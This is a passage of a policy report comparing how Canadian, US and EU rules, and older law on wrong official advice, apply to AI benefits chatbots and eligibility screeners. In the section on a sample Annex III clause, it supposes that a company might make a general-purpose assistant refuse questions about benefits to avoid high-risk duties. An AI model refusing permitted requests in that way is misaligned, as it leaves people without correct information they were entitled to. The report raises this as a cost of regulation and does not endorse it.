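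Canada's directive covers software that summarises a client's circumstances so that an officer can determine eligibility. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* counts a decision as partly automated even if the system only gives information to an officer, who then decides. Under the European Commission's draft, similar software could fall outside the high-risk tier if the official still reviewed the underlying documents. Colorado also excludes software that organises information for human review, unless it produces a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome.

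The Canadian guide excludes systems that apply straightforward legal criteria, such as a minimum age of 18, without replacing judgment. But the council chatbot wrongly treated a savings limit as this kind of simple rule. A department that overlooked the exemption from that limit could also wrongly conclude that its software was too simple to fall under the directive.

In Colorado, the mark must be a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one, and it must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or classifying the person or by recommending a result. If the official would have refused the claim anyway, the state could struggle to show that the mark affected the outcome.

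The attorney general can write presumptions to deal with this problem, but the details are in dispute. 葉 (2026) reported in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* that the attorney general's office offered a low and a high version of the test for a non-trivial factor in August. Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that the presumption in the October draft should be narrower and closer to the statute. Consumer groups asked for stronger rules, according to the privacy organisation EPIC.

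M-25-21 sets a higher bar. Its definition of high-impact AI, quoted in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, requires the output to be "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The word "a" allows for more than one principal basis. The software would fall within the category if an official did little more than confirm its output, but not if the official treated that output as a minor hint.

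New York City's hiring law covers software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's discretion. Under the city's implementing rules, this happens when the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law doesn't cover an employer that counts the score for 30% of the total and the interview for 40%.

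California's threshold is the highest. Its definition, quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker, covers technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. Under the conditions described in Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, the official's review would take the software outside the rules if the official knew how to interpret the output, weighed it with other information and had authority to change the decision. The state's regulator narrowed its definition after Governor Gavin Newsom urged caution to protect the AI industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*.

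The Los Angeles trial with caseworkers supports a low threshold for regulating software that advises officials. Incorrect suggestions made the caseworkers' answers much worse even though they were free to reject them, so software can do harm without replacing anyone's judgment. But correct suggestions helped even more than incorrect ones hurt, and a low threshold might keep a good tool out of the office by imposing heavy duties on it.

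### Canada's impact levels

In Canada, some of a department's duties depend on how much impact its system could have. The department must complete a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, and publish the results. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 75. If the safeguards earn at least 80% of their maximum, the department deducts 15% from the risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum risk score, determines the system's impact level: little or none (level I, up to 25%), moderate (level II, up to 50%), high (level III, up to 75%) or very high (level IV, above 75%).

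A system with 92 risk points scores 54%, which puts it at level III. Good safeguards lower its score to 78.2 points, or 46%, which puts it at level II. Under the 2023 version of the directive, a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV, but software may decide alone at levels I and II.

The questionnaire is weak at capturing harm to people who never apply. A department that does not know the answer to a question is supposed to choose the lowest-scoring option. Departments rarely know how many people a tool has discouraged from applying, because those people leave no file, so not knowing about this harm would lower the score.

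### What auditors found in New York

Among the American thresholds, only New York City's has a published record of enforcement. Employers who use a covered tool must commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results and notify candidates (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli examined how the city enforced these duties between July 2023 and June 2025.

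The comptroller's auditors found 17 possible violations at 32 companies where the city's own review had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). According to the comptroller's press release, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished, the city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Job applicants therefore often did not know that a tool had screened them.

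These were potential violations at 32 companies, a sample too small to estimate compliance across the city. The threshold probably makes enforcement harder, because employers decide for themselves whether a score outweighs their other criteria. An employer that decides it doesn't is not required to post an audit, so outsiders can't distinguish it from one that ignores the law. The city has agreed to most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, and New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

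Canada's lower threshold removes some of this uncertainty because a department doesn't have to measure how heavily its officers rely on a system. It still has to decide whether the system assists their judgment at all.

Colorado may face the same problem as New York, and with fewer staff. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and lawmakers budgeted $46,190 for 2026–27, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time post. Until 2030, a company normally gets 60 days to correct a violation, if it can be corrected, before the attorney general can sue. The attorney general's department also plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, according to Crenshaw, who objects that such a promise is not binding.

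### Whose decision counts

Canada's guide treats an official's chatbot differently from a claimant's, even though both can give the same answer from the same model. A chatbot that recommends a course of action to officers is in scope, but one that directs clients to government websites is not.

The guide has no example of a chatbot that tells clients whether they are eligible, but the directive probably does not cover tool B, the official screener. The directive covers systems that make an administrative decision or "a related assessment about a client", and the guide's list of covered activities includes generating an assessment or classification of a client, without mentioning an officer. Tool B does generate an assessment. However, the assessment must be related to an administrative decision, which the 2023 directive defines as one that an authorised official makes under legal powers.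 If a department discards the screener's result, there may be no decision to which the assessment relates.

The wording of M-25-21 may help the woman more, despite its higher threshold. The definition refers to decisions or actions with a significant effect on a person's access to "critical government resources or services", and it does not specify who decides or acts. America.gov only provides information for now, but suppose it began telling users whether they probably qualify for a federal benefit. Someone who gave up because of its answer would have made a decision with a material effect on their own access, and the answer would have been the principal basis for that decision.

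This reading is possible, but a federal agency would have good grounds to reject it. The memorandum governs how agencies use AI, so "decisions or actions" most naturally means the agencies' own. Even if the wider reading were accepted, it would not help people who use state screeners for SNAP or Medicaid, because the memorandum binds only federal agencies.

Colorado's law explicitly covers public benefits, including "eligibility and renewal determinations". It defines a consequential decision as a "decision, determination, or action made about a consumer" that relates, among other things, to access or eligibility. If a screening tool tells someone "you probably do not qualify", that could count as a determination about their eligibility.

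An exemption in the same law gives this reading some support. It excludes chatbots that answer consumers' questions or make recommendations to them, provided that nobody markets or intends them for use in a consequential decision and that a use policy forbids that use. Lawmakers would hardly have needed this exemption if the law could never apply to advice to consumers. But they may have been thinking of a bank or landlord using a general-purpose assistant to assess applicants, in which case the exemption is weak evidence about whether the law covers screeners.

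Other parts of the law suggest that someone other than the user must make the decision. The tool's output must be a factor "used in making" the decision, and the organisation that deploys the tool must send an explanation within 30 days of making an adverse decision. It is also unclear whether a county benefits office must comply, because the duties fall on those doing business in Colorado. The law would more clearly cover a private contractor that decides claims for the county. The narrower reading seems more likely to be accepted for a screener whose answer goes only to the user.

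Under the wider one, the woman could correct wrong data about herself and ask for a human review, to the extent "commercially reasonable". The reviewer would have to examine the primary evidence without defaulting to the software's output, and a trained reviewer might ask about Pension Credit. She could not demand that the council correct the verdict directly, because the right to correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores.

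The rules on jobs also tend not to cover the period before someone applies. New York's implementing rules define a candidate as someone who has already applied for a specific position, so an employer can use AI without an audit to choose whom to invite to apply. Colorado excludes advertising and marketing from consequential decisions. California's regulator removed advertising from its definition of significant decisions before finishing its rules. The EU's Annex III, by contrast, includes targeted job advertisements. An older US rule against discouraging people from applying for credit, discussed in the next section, does cover this period.

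### Tools A to F

California's rules and New York's law would cover none of the six tools. California's rules apply to significant decisions about finances, housing, education, employment and health care, and do not list public benefits. New York's law covers only employment. The table therefore shows the other three rules and assumes that a public authority in the relevant place runs tools A to D.

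| Tool | Canadian directive | M-25-21 | Colorado from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: general chatbot | No, if it only explains or directs people to websites | No | No, if it meets the conditions for exempt chatbots |
| B: official screener | Probably not, unless officials see the result | Unclear, because the wording does not specify whose decision | Probably not, unless the verdict itself is a determination |
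| C: matching and pre-filling | Yes, if it gives officials its own summary or assessment | Same as B | Same as B |
| D: model that selects whom to invite | Unclear, because an invitation may not affect legal interests | Unclear, because one invitation may not be significant | Probably not, if outreach counts as marketing |
| E: private screener | No | No, if no federal agency uses it | Same as B, if the charity or firm does business there |
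| F: general-purpose assistant | No | No, for a person's own questions | No, if it meets the conditions for exempt chatbots |

Canada's directive also does not bind the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the country's main child benefit, or cover the social assistance programs that provinces run.

### Would a lower threshold help someone who has not applied?

The Canadian, Colorado and California rules apply when a tool's output has enough influence on an official's decision, but their thresholds differ. Canada's rule covers tools with almost any influence, while California's covers only tools that almost completely control the decision. Colorado's threshold is closer to Canada's. Lowering the threshold brings in more tools that advise officials. It would not bring in tool B when the tool advises the woman and she does not claim, because no official makes a decision for the tool to influence.

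If the authority saved tool B's answer and showed it to the official who handles a later claim, Canada's directive would then apply, and Colorado's law might too if the answer affected the outcome. But the safeguards would mostly help people who claimed despite the advice. Someone who believed a wrong "no" and didn't claim would still have no decision to contest. She would benefit only indirectly, for instance if the department's tests for accuracy or bias exposed the missing exemption.

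The reasoning about w does not apply to tool D, because the authority does make a decision when it chooses whom to contact. If nobody reviews the model's list, w is 1, which meets even California's level of influence. Whether a rule covers tool D depends on whether it counts choosing whom to contact as a decision about access to the benefit. In Canada, the guide extends the directive to any decision with "the potential to affect" a person's interests. An official could argue that tool D falls outside the directive because a household without a letter keeps all its legal rights, but the guide's broad wording makes that argument uncertain.

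Under the Canadian exclusion, a department does not have to answer the assessment's 106 questions before launching a chatbot that helps people find the right benefits page. This can increase take-up, because people who would never have looked may then claim. If the department later let the chatbot comment on users' own chances of qualifying, the directive might still not apply. The guide suggests that departments consider following the directive voluntarily for AI outside its scope. The assessment is about the effects of administrative decisions, so a department that did this for a screener would have to adapt it to count people who never receive a decision.

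## How older law treats wrong advice and deterred applicants

The woman who gave up on Housing Benefit has no official decision to contest, and most AI rules apply only where there is one. Courts and legislatures faced this problem decades before chatbots, because officials also give wrong answers to people who then do not apply. Some legal systems made claimants bear the loss. Others treated them as if they had applied on the day of the wrong answer, or banned discouraging people from applying.

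### Two Americans who trusted an official

On 12 June 1974 a divorced mother named Hansen spent about 15 minutes with Don Connelly, a field representative of the US Social Security Administration. She asked about mother's insurance benefits, which the agency paid to women raising the child of a worker who had died. Connelly told her she was not eligible because she was already divorced when the child's father died. But an amendment had made women like her eligible a year and a half earlier. She left without filing a written application.

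Hansen learned of the mistake in May 1975, applied, and received the 12 months of back payments that the law allowed. She also wanted the 12 months before the interview, which she would have received if she had applied that day. Her lawyers argued estoppel, a doctrine that stops someone from going back on a statement that another person has relied on. An appeals court agreed with her, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed its ruling in *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981). The majority held that courts could not waive Congress's requirement that people file an application to receive the benefit.

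Connelly had also ignored his agency's 13-volume manual, which told staff to recommend a written application to anyone unsure of their eligibility. But the majority held that the manual had no legal force, and added that Connelly had not caused Hansen to make any mistake that she "could not correct at any time".

Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, thought this ignored the obvious fact that applicants who do not know the law inevitably give an official's preliminary advice "great weight". He added that advising them was Connelly's job. Marshall's argument is stronger here. Hansen could apply later, but she had no reason to until she learned that Connelly was wrong, and by then she could no longer claim the earlier payments.

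Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with poor eyesight, was already receiving a disability pension when he lost part of it by following wrong advice. In 1986, while working as a school bus driver, he asked a Navy personnel office how much overtime he could work without losing the pension. A specialist explained a rule that Congress had replaced in 1982 and gave him an outdated official form that stated the same rule. He earned $19,936 that year, which was over the new limit, and lost six months of pension payments, worth $3,993.

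In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court refused to order payment because the Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only as Congress has authorised, and no statute authorised paying Richmond. Suing for damages would not have helped him either, because the law that lets people sue the federal government for wrongs by its staff excludes misrepresentation, whether careless or deliberate.

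Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, also gave a practical reason. If agencies had to pay for wrong answers, they would give fewer answers, and people who cannot afford private advice would lose the most. Opponents of liability for benefits chatbots can make the same argument today. Kennedy also considered the danger that, without liability, a government might save money by telling its staff to mislead claimants. He replied that Congress could always provide a remedy, as it already had for Social Security.

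### Treating the misinformed person as having applied

In December 1989, six months before the Richmond ruling, Congress addressed cases like Hansen's in section 402(j)(5) of title 42 of the US Code. If someone did not apply because a Social Security Administration employee misinformed them about their eligibility, the agency treats them as having applied on the day they were misinformed, or on the day they met the other conditions if that was later. A parallel provision covers Supplemental Security Income (SSI), which supports people with low incomes who are old, blind or disabled.

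The filing date can go back much further than the usual 12 months. In one example from the Social Security Administration's regulation, *Deemed Filing Date Based on Misinformation*, an employee tells a 60-year-old widow that she must be 62 to claim. When she returns at 62 and learns of the mistake, she can ask for the two years of benefits she missed. In another example, which resembles the council chatbot's mistake, an employee tells a 22-year-old who is too ill to work that she has not paid in for long enough, forgetting the special rules for people who become disabled before 31.

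To get the earlier date, a person has to satisfy several conditions:

- An employee gave the information while acting in an official capacity.
- The person had specifically asked about eligibility, either their own or that of someone they could apply for.
- The answer was incorrect, misleading or incomplete, given the facts that the employee knew or should have known.
- The answer caused the person not to apply.
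- The person, or someone entitled to act for them, has since filed an actual application and explained the error in writing.

The agency prefers written proof, such as a letter it sent or its own record of a call. Without that, it considers other evidence, such as a statement from the employee or from a neighbour who came along to the office. The claimant's own account is never enough alone. According to the Social Security Administration's staff manual, *Misinformation* (2023), the claimant has the burden of proof, but staff should decide in the claimant's favour unless there is reasonable doubt or clear evidence to the contrary. The employee accused of the error does not make the decision, and a claimant who loses can appeal.

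The remedy does not cover general pamphlets, media reports, or advice from other government bodies, and it generally does not cover a failure to volunteer information. When the Social Security Administration wrote the regulation, one commenter asked it to include people who had never inquired about a benefit but had given staff facts that pointed to one. The agency refused in *Deemed Application Date Based on Misinformation* (1994), because the failure to apply must be "the direct result" of misinformation. The manual is slightly broader. In one of its examples, a parent calls about benefits, mentions a disabled daughter, and is told only that the family's income is too high. Staff should treat the failure to mention the daughter's own possible claim as misinformation.

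Kennedy's fear that liability would reduce advice seems exaggerated for this kind of remedy. In 1994 the agency expected about 1,000 people a year to fill in the claim form. It pays them only what they would have received with correct advice, so wrong advice costs the agency little more than correct advice would have.

The remedy would not have helped Richmond, because he had earned more than the pension rules allowed and a different date would not have changed that. It would not have helped Hansen either, because it covers Social Security misinformation only from 1983 on.

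### Advice from the agency's software

AARP, an American organisation for older people, reports that automation handled 1.6 million of the roughly 5.1 million calls to the Social Security Administration's national number in September 2025. Suppose the agency's phone bot gave the 60-year-old widow the same wrong answer. The statute covers misinformation from an "officer or employee", and a bot is neither. The regulation also refers to what the employee was or should have been aware of, which is hard to apply to software.

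The widow could argue that an answer from the agency's software is a statement by the agency, just as a letter is. The regulation accepts a letter from the agency as the best kind of evidence, even though computers produce many official letters. The manual excludes general information on the agency's website because that information leaves out exceptions, but a conclusion about one person's facts is not general information. These are fair arguments about the purpose of the remedy, but the word "employee" counts heavily against them, and neither the statute nor the regulation mentions automated answers.

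If the agency excluded the bot, it would be refusing claims that are unusually easy to prove. Hansen and Connelly had only their memories of a short conversation, whereas a bot can keep a record of what the widow asked and what it answered.

### British rules on late claims

Britain's 1987 regulations on claims and payments, as later amended, also let people backdate late claims for certain benefits, such as Income Support, by up to three months. Accepted reasons include being led to believe that a claim would fail, either by an official or by written advice from a solicitor, a local authority or someone working in an advice agency. This is broader than the American remedy, because the state pays even when someone else made the mistake. A council chatbot's written reply might well count as advice from "a local authority".

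Universal Credit has replaced most of those benefits for people of working age, and its rules are stricter. A late claim can be backdated by one month at most, and only for certain reasons. These include an outage of the official computer system but not wrong advice, even when that system gave it.

The woman with £18,000 in savings is a pensioner, so she can backdate her Housing Benefit claim three months without having to justify the delay. If she was entitled to £3,700 a year and discovered the exemption 18 months after the chatbot's reply, she would have missed £5,550 and would recover £925. She would recover the full £5,550 if her application were dated to the day of the reply.

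### The right to apply

Some American rules protect the right to apply for benefits, whether or not the person is eligible. A household can apply for SNAP on the day it first contacts an office, and the regulations require staff to encourage people who express interest to file that same day. Under the Medicaid regulations, states must give anyone who wants it the "opportunity to apply" without delay. In both programs, staff therefore may not withhold the form from people who seem unlikely to qualify.

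New York City tested these rules in the late 1990s, when it began turning its welfare offices into "job centers" meant to steer people towards work and other alternatives to cash assistance. In *Reynolds v. Giuliani*, a lawsuit filed in December 1998, poor New Yorkers complained that staff sent them away without forms, told them to come back another day, or wrongly said no emergency help was available. Federal law gave the city much more freedom to discourage claims for cash assistance than for food stamps or Medicaid, but the same offices handled all three.

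In January 1999 Judge William Pauley ordered the city to let people apply for food stamps and Medicaid on their first visit, and stopped it from opening more job centers until it had corrected the problems. He ruled for the plaintiffs again in 2005, after a trial. The case partly answers Super's point that critics struggle to identify people a hurdle has deterred. The plaintiffs had met resistance at an office, so they knew that something had happened to them. They could also sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and the court could change how the offices worked without identifying each person who had left.

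A state that made people pass an online screener before showing them the SNAP form would very probably violate the right to apply. An optional screener is harder to challenge, because someone who reads "you probably do not qualify" can still open the form. The duty to encourage applications might support a challenge, but the regulations were written for people who visit or phone an office.

### Germany's duty to advise

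German law starts from the authority's duty to advise. Book I of the Social Code contains three separate duties:

- Under section 13, benefits authorities must inform the public in general about rights and duties.
- Under section 14, everyone has a right to individual advice from the authority responsible for the benefit.
- Under section 15, designated bodies, including the statutory health insurers, must direct people to the right authority and answer questions as far as they can.

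The code does not state what happens when an authority fails to do this, so the Federal Social Court developed a remedy, the *sozialrechtlicher Herstellungsanspruch*, or social-law claim to restoration. It requires the authority to put people in the position they would have been in with correct advice. A claimant has to show that the authority breached a duty, usually the duty to advise, and that the breach caused the loss of a benefit. The claimant does not have to prove that an official was careless. The authority must also be able to repair the loss by lawful means.

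Treating a late application as if it had arrived on time is the standard example of such a step. The claim cannot be used to change facts, so if unemployment benefit required someone to register in person and they never did, the courts will not treat them as registered. The courts also normally limit back payments to four years. Richmond would probably have failed in Germany too, because no lawful official step could have reduced what he earned.

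The German duty goes further than the American remedy when nobody has asked a question. An official who is handling someone's case and sees an obvious option that any sensible person would take must mention it. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, which hears claims for damages against officials, considered the case of a severely disabled man who had received basic income support for years. The office had never told him that he might be entitled to a larger disability pension from a different authority. The court held that the office should at least have told him to seek advice from the pension insurer, and sent the case back to the lower court.

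Germany's claim would fit an official screener better than the American remedy, because the duty belongs to the authority rather than to a particular employee. An authority that uses software to give individual advice would struggle to argue that the advice was not its own. It is less certain whether the claim would cover general information. Section 13 does not give individuals a right to be informed, but courts have accepted claims based on official leaflets that were wrong or misleading. If a chatbot stated the savings limit without mentioning the exemption, a court could treat the answer as misleading or as only a failure to inform.

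### Discouraging people from applying for credit

American credit law bans some discouragement of would-be applicants. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating against an "applicant". The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the first regulations, thought this left a gap, so in 1975 it banned statements that discourage people from applying, to protect them against "discriminatory acts occurring before an application is initiated". The ban is now section 1002.4(b) of Regulation B, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for it.

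The gap is the same as in benefits, but the ban covers only discouragement connected with a protected characteristic, such as race, sex, age or income from public assistance. A lender's chatbot that told the 71-year-old woman not to bother applying because she lives on Pension Credit would be a clear case of banned discouragement, but one that only got the lender's minimum income wrong would not.

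The main court test was *CFPB v. Townstone Financial*. The CFPB sued a Chicago mortgage company in 2020 over remarks on its radio show and podcast, which the agency said would discourage Black people from seeking loans. A district judge dismissed the case in 2023 because the Act mentions only applicants. In July 2024 a federal appeals court reversed, holding that the ban fits the Act and that Congress had given regulators broad power to prevent evasion. The company settled for $105,000. In 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB asked the court to cancel the settlement, and the judge refused.

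The CFPB then rewrote the ban in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which finalised a proposal from November 2025.

| | Before | Since 21 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements banned | Those that would discourage a reasonable person from applying, on a protected ground | Those that would make a reasonable person believe the lender would refuse them or give worse terms because of a protected characteristic |
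| Lender's knowledge | Not mentioned | The lender knows or should know that the statement has this effect |
| Audience | Applicants or possible applicants | The lender must direct the statement at them |
| Advertising aimed at one group | Not addressed in the ban itself | Encouraging one group cannot count as discouraging another |

Regulation B still lists telling a retired person not to bother applying for credit as an example of banned conduct. It now expressly allows statements supporting local police and advice to check a neighbourhood's crime figures before buying a home. The National Consumer Law Center criticises the change as a substantial weakening in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. The CFPB answers that giving consumers a negative impression should not be enough to break the law.

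The new wording also doesn't cover enquiries that get no reply, like some of those in the experiment with American mortgage loan officers, because the ban now applies only to words and images directed at possible applicants. A lender could use a model to choose whom to encourage, and the people it left out would have no grounds for complaint under this section.

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued the CFPB on 27 May 2026. They did not ask the court to suspend the changes during the case, so the new version applies to lenders. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law firm's blog, reports that written arguments are due to end on 12 January 2027 and that the losing side will probably appeal.

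### A company's chatbot in court

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's wrong advice concerns an airline. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days, but it also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund. Moffatt, who had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

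In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot, rejecting its suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. To succeed in such a claim, a customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. The tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

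Moffatt v. Air Canada helps benefits claimants mainly because the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and did not look for an employee responsible for the error. But Moffatt was a paying customer, and a small-claims tribunal's decision does not bind other courts. He could also use the ticket price to show his loss, whereas a pensioner who was wrongly told not to apply would have to prove both that she would have applied and that her claim would have succeeded.

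### Who pays, for what, and on what proof

| Rule | Who answers for the error | What must be proved | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Richmond | Nobody | Proof of wrong advice does not help | Only what the ordinary rules allow |
| US deemed application date | Social Security Administration | An employee's wrong answer to a specific question stopped the person from applying | Benefits from the day of the wrong answer |
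| British 1987 regulations | The state, even if an outside adviser was wrong | The advice led the person to expect a refusal | Up to three months |
| Right to apply for SNAP and Medicaid | The state or local agency | The office blocked or delayed applications | A chance to apply, and court orders to change practice |
| German claim to restoration | The benefits authority | A breached duty, a resulting loss and a lawful way to repair it | The position that correct advice would have produced |
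| Regulation B | The lender | A statement of the banned kind | Usually nothing directly, but regulators can seek penalties |
| Moffatt | The company | A careless untrue statement, reasonable reliance and a loss | Damages |

Under all the rules that pay money, people get nothing unless they find out about the mistake. Hansen took 11 months to find out, and the disabled 22-year-old in the regulation's example learns of hers only by chance, from an article. Regulation B is the main exception, since a regulator can act on the statement itself without having to find anyone who believed it.

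The next table shows how the three remedies that come closest to compensating for wrong advice would apply to each of the six test tools, assuming that the tool operates in the country named in each column.

| Tool | US deemed date | German claim | Negligence, as in Moffatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: general chatbot | No, because general information does not count | Possible, if the information is wrong or misleading | Possible |
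| B: official screener | Doubtful, because no employee gave the answer | Probably yes | Possible, but courts may be more cautious with public bodies |
| C: matching and pre-filling | Doubtful, as for B | Probably yes, if it omits an obvious benefit | Harder, because the error is an omission |
| D: model that selects whom to invite | No, because the person asked nothing | Usually no, without an existing case | No, because there is no statement |
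| E: private screener | No | No, because a charity is not a benefits authority | Possible, but harder for a free service |
| F: general-purpose assistant | No | No | Uncertain, because the company is not describing its own service |

The German claim covers the most official tools, but it does not help someone who relied on a charity or an AI company. The British regulations are unusual in accepting a private adviser's mistake as a reason for a late claim. The adviser does not have to pay, so a charity can offer help without risking its budget, and the state pays only what it would have owed after correct advice.

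## Ways to cover advisory tools, and what each would cost

People who lose money through wrong advice can sometimes recover it, but usually only after they learn of the mistake. AI law could prevent more of these mistakes, but its strictest duties may not apply to the tools that make them. The European Commission, national governments and benefits authorities could each change that. Some of the options below come from campaign groups, courts or American practice. Others are constructed from existing law and are marked as such.

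### Settling the question in the Commission's guidelines

The European Commission could remove most of the doubt about tool B, the official screener, by adding this sentence to its final guidelines: "A system that an authority offers to the public, and that tells people whether they are likely to qualify, evaluates eligibility even if no official sees the result." The wording is this report's own, but it follows the Commission's mammogram example, in which the eligibility check also comes before any application.

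A second change would deal with tool C, which matches people to benefits. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) leave software that identifies people in need of preventive care outside the high-risk tier only if nobody uses its output to influence access. Their example of a matching tool has no such condition. Adding the same condition would leave almost no matching tools outside the tier, because any tool that suggests one benefit and not another influences access. It would be better to leave a matching tool outside the tier only if it never leaves out a benefit because the person seems not to meet an eligibility rule.

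CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* describes a submission in which the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, asks for two related changes. It wants the guidelines to cover AI that administers tax credits where this affects access to social support, and to keep treating any system that materially influences decisions as high-risk. The tax credit change would help people whose support comes through the tax system, but the material influence change would do little for someone who never claims.

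Both constructed changes would cover only tools that authorities run or commission, so they would leave out tools E and F. Providers and authorities would bear the cost of meeting the high-risk duties.

A council could object that the Commission was adding a use to the law while claiming to interpret it. It could cite the draft's section on education, which treats software that recommends courses to students as not high-risk because no school or university uses it and it only helps students make informed choices. A screener also helps residents make a choice, but the council runs it. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could side with the council. But the Commission can correct guidelines far more easily than legislation, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that there is no formal timetable for adopting them.

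### Adding a use to Annex III

If the words "evaluate the eligibility" do not stretch far enough, the Commission can add new ones. It would do this by delegated act, a law that the Commission adopts under a power the European Parliament and the Council have given it. Future of Life Institute's *Article 7*, an annotated copy of the provision, contains two conditions:

- The system belongs to one of the areas that Annex III already lists.
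- Its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is at least as great as the risk from systems already on the list.

Advisory tools meet the first condition, because the fifth area is access to essential services and benefits. That area's title does not mention public authorities, so the Commission could in principle add private screeners too.

For the second condition, the Commission must weigh eleven criteria. The table groups them and applies them to tool B.

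| Criteria | Tool B | Supports adding it? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and extent of use | Official chatbots are spreading, but screeners are less common | Partly |
| Amount and sensitivity of data | Income and savings, and health data for disability benefits | Yes |
| Autonomy and human override | No official checks the answer, but the user can ignore it | Partly |
| Harm or serious concerns so far | Tests show wrong answers, but nobody records the people who gave up | Weakly |
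| Size of the harm and who suffers it | Thousands of euros a year, often for people in unusual situations | Yes |
| Dependence on the outcome | Anyone can claim anyway | No |
| Imbalance of power | Users are often poor, old or ill, and the authority knows the rules | Yes |
| Reversibility | A later claim may not recover earlier payments | Yes |
| Benefits of the system | Possibly large, for people who would not have claimed | No |
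| Redress and prevention in existing EU law | Little for people who never claim | Yes |

The criterion on past harm disadvantages people who never apply. The Commission looks for evidence such as reports or documented allegations to national authorities, and someone who was wrongly told they didn't qualify, and believed it, has nothing to report. But the Commission may also use other reports, which could include published tests. So a charity that wanted a new entry could put matched questions to official screeners and send the Commission any wrong answers as evidence.

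The criterion on redress refers only to EU law and excludes claims for damages, so a national remedy such as the German claim to restoration would not count against a new entry.

Tool B probably meets the second condition. An entitled person who is wrongly told "no" before claiming loses the same money as one whose claim is wrongly refused, and has fewer ways to challenge the answer. The main counterargument is that nobody has to follow a screener's advice. Tool D, which selects whom to invite, has a weaker case because it takes nothing from the people it doesn't select.

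The procedure is slower than changing the guidelines. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Parliament and the Council each have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend that by another three months. The act can take effect sooner if both tell the Commission they will not object. According to the Future of Life Institute, Article 7 applies from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. If the Commission cannot use its Article 7 power before then, a new entry would probably not take effect until 2028.

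The Commission must also review Annex III every year, which gives outsiders a regular chance to propose additions. Its 2025 questionnaire, which Access Now answered in *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* (2025), had a section for such proposals. vzbv's *Public Consultation of the European Commission on High-Risk AI Systems* (2025), the reply from Germany's federation of consumer organisations, asked for three additions: pricing and underwriting for kinds of insurance not already listed, debt collection, and software that landlords use to rank tenants. It opposed removing any existing entry and did not propose adding benefits advice.

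### A sample clause

An entry for advisory tools could follow the rule on targeted job advertisements. This draft is a construction:

> 5(e) AI systems intended for use by or on behalf of public authorities to determine which natural persons learn of essential public assistance benefits and services, or to encourage or discourage individual applications for them, in particular by targeting invitations, selecting the benefits suggested to a person, or indicating a person's likely eligibility.

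The opening words adapt the Commission's explanation of why targeted job advertising matters. The Commission's limits on the job rule could carry over as well:

- General publicity would stay outside, as advertisements for an employer's brand do. This keeps tool A out as long as it only explains the rules.
- A notice about Pension Credit that appears on every page about pensions would stay outside, because every visitor can see it.
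- A letter to everyone who has reached pension age would stay outside, because age is a condition of the benefit itself.

The clause would cover tools B, C and D. Most of them would also profile people, so their providers could not use the Article 6(3) filter. The clause would not cover AI that rewrites an authority's notices, even if the new text discourages people from applying, because everyone gets the same text.

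Deleting the words about public authorities would extend coverage to tool E and possibly tool F. This could backfire for tool F, because a company can keep a general-purpose assistant out of the high-risk tier by consistently excluding high-risk uses. It would therefore have a reason to make the assistant refuse questions about benefits. Those refusals would prevent some wrong answers, but they would also keep many people from getting correct ones.

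### Would authorities withdraw useful tools?

Anyone who proposes high-risk duties for advisory tools has to address their cost, whether the duties come from the guidelines or from a new entry. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra compliance costs per system for certain high-risk systems. The higher figure would fund a benefit of €2,400 a year for about 17 people for one year.

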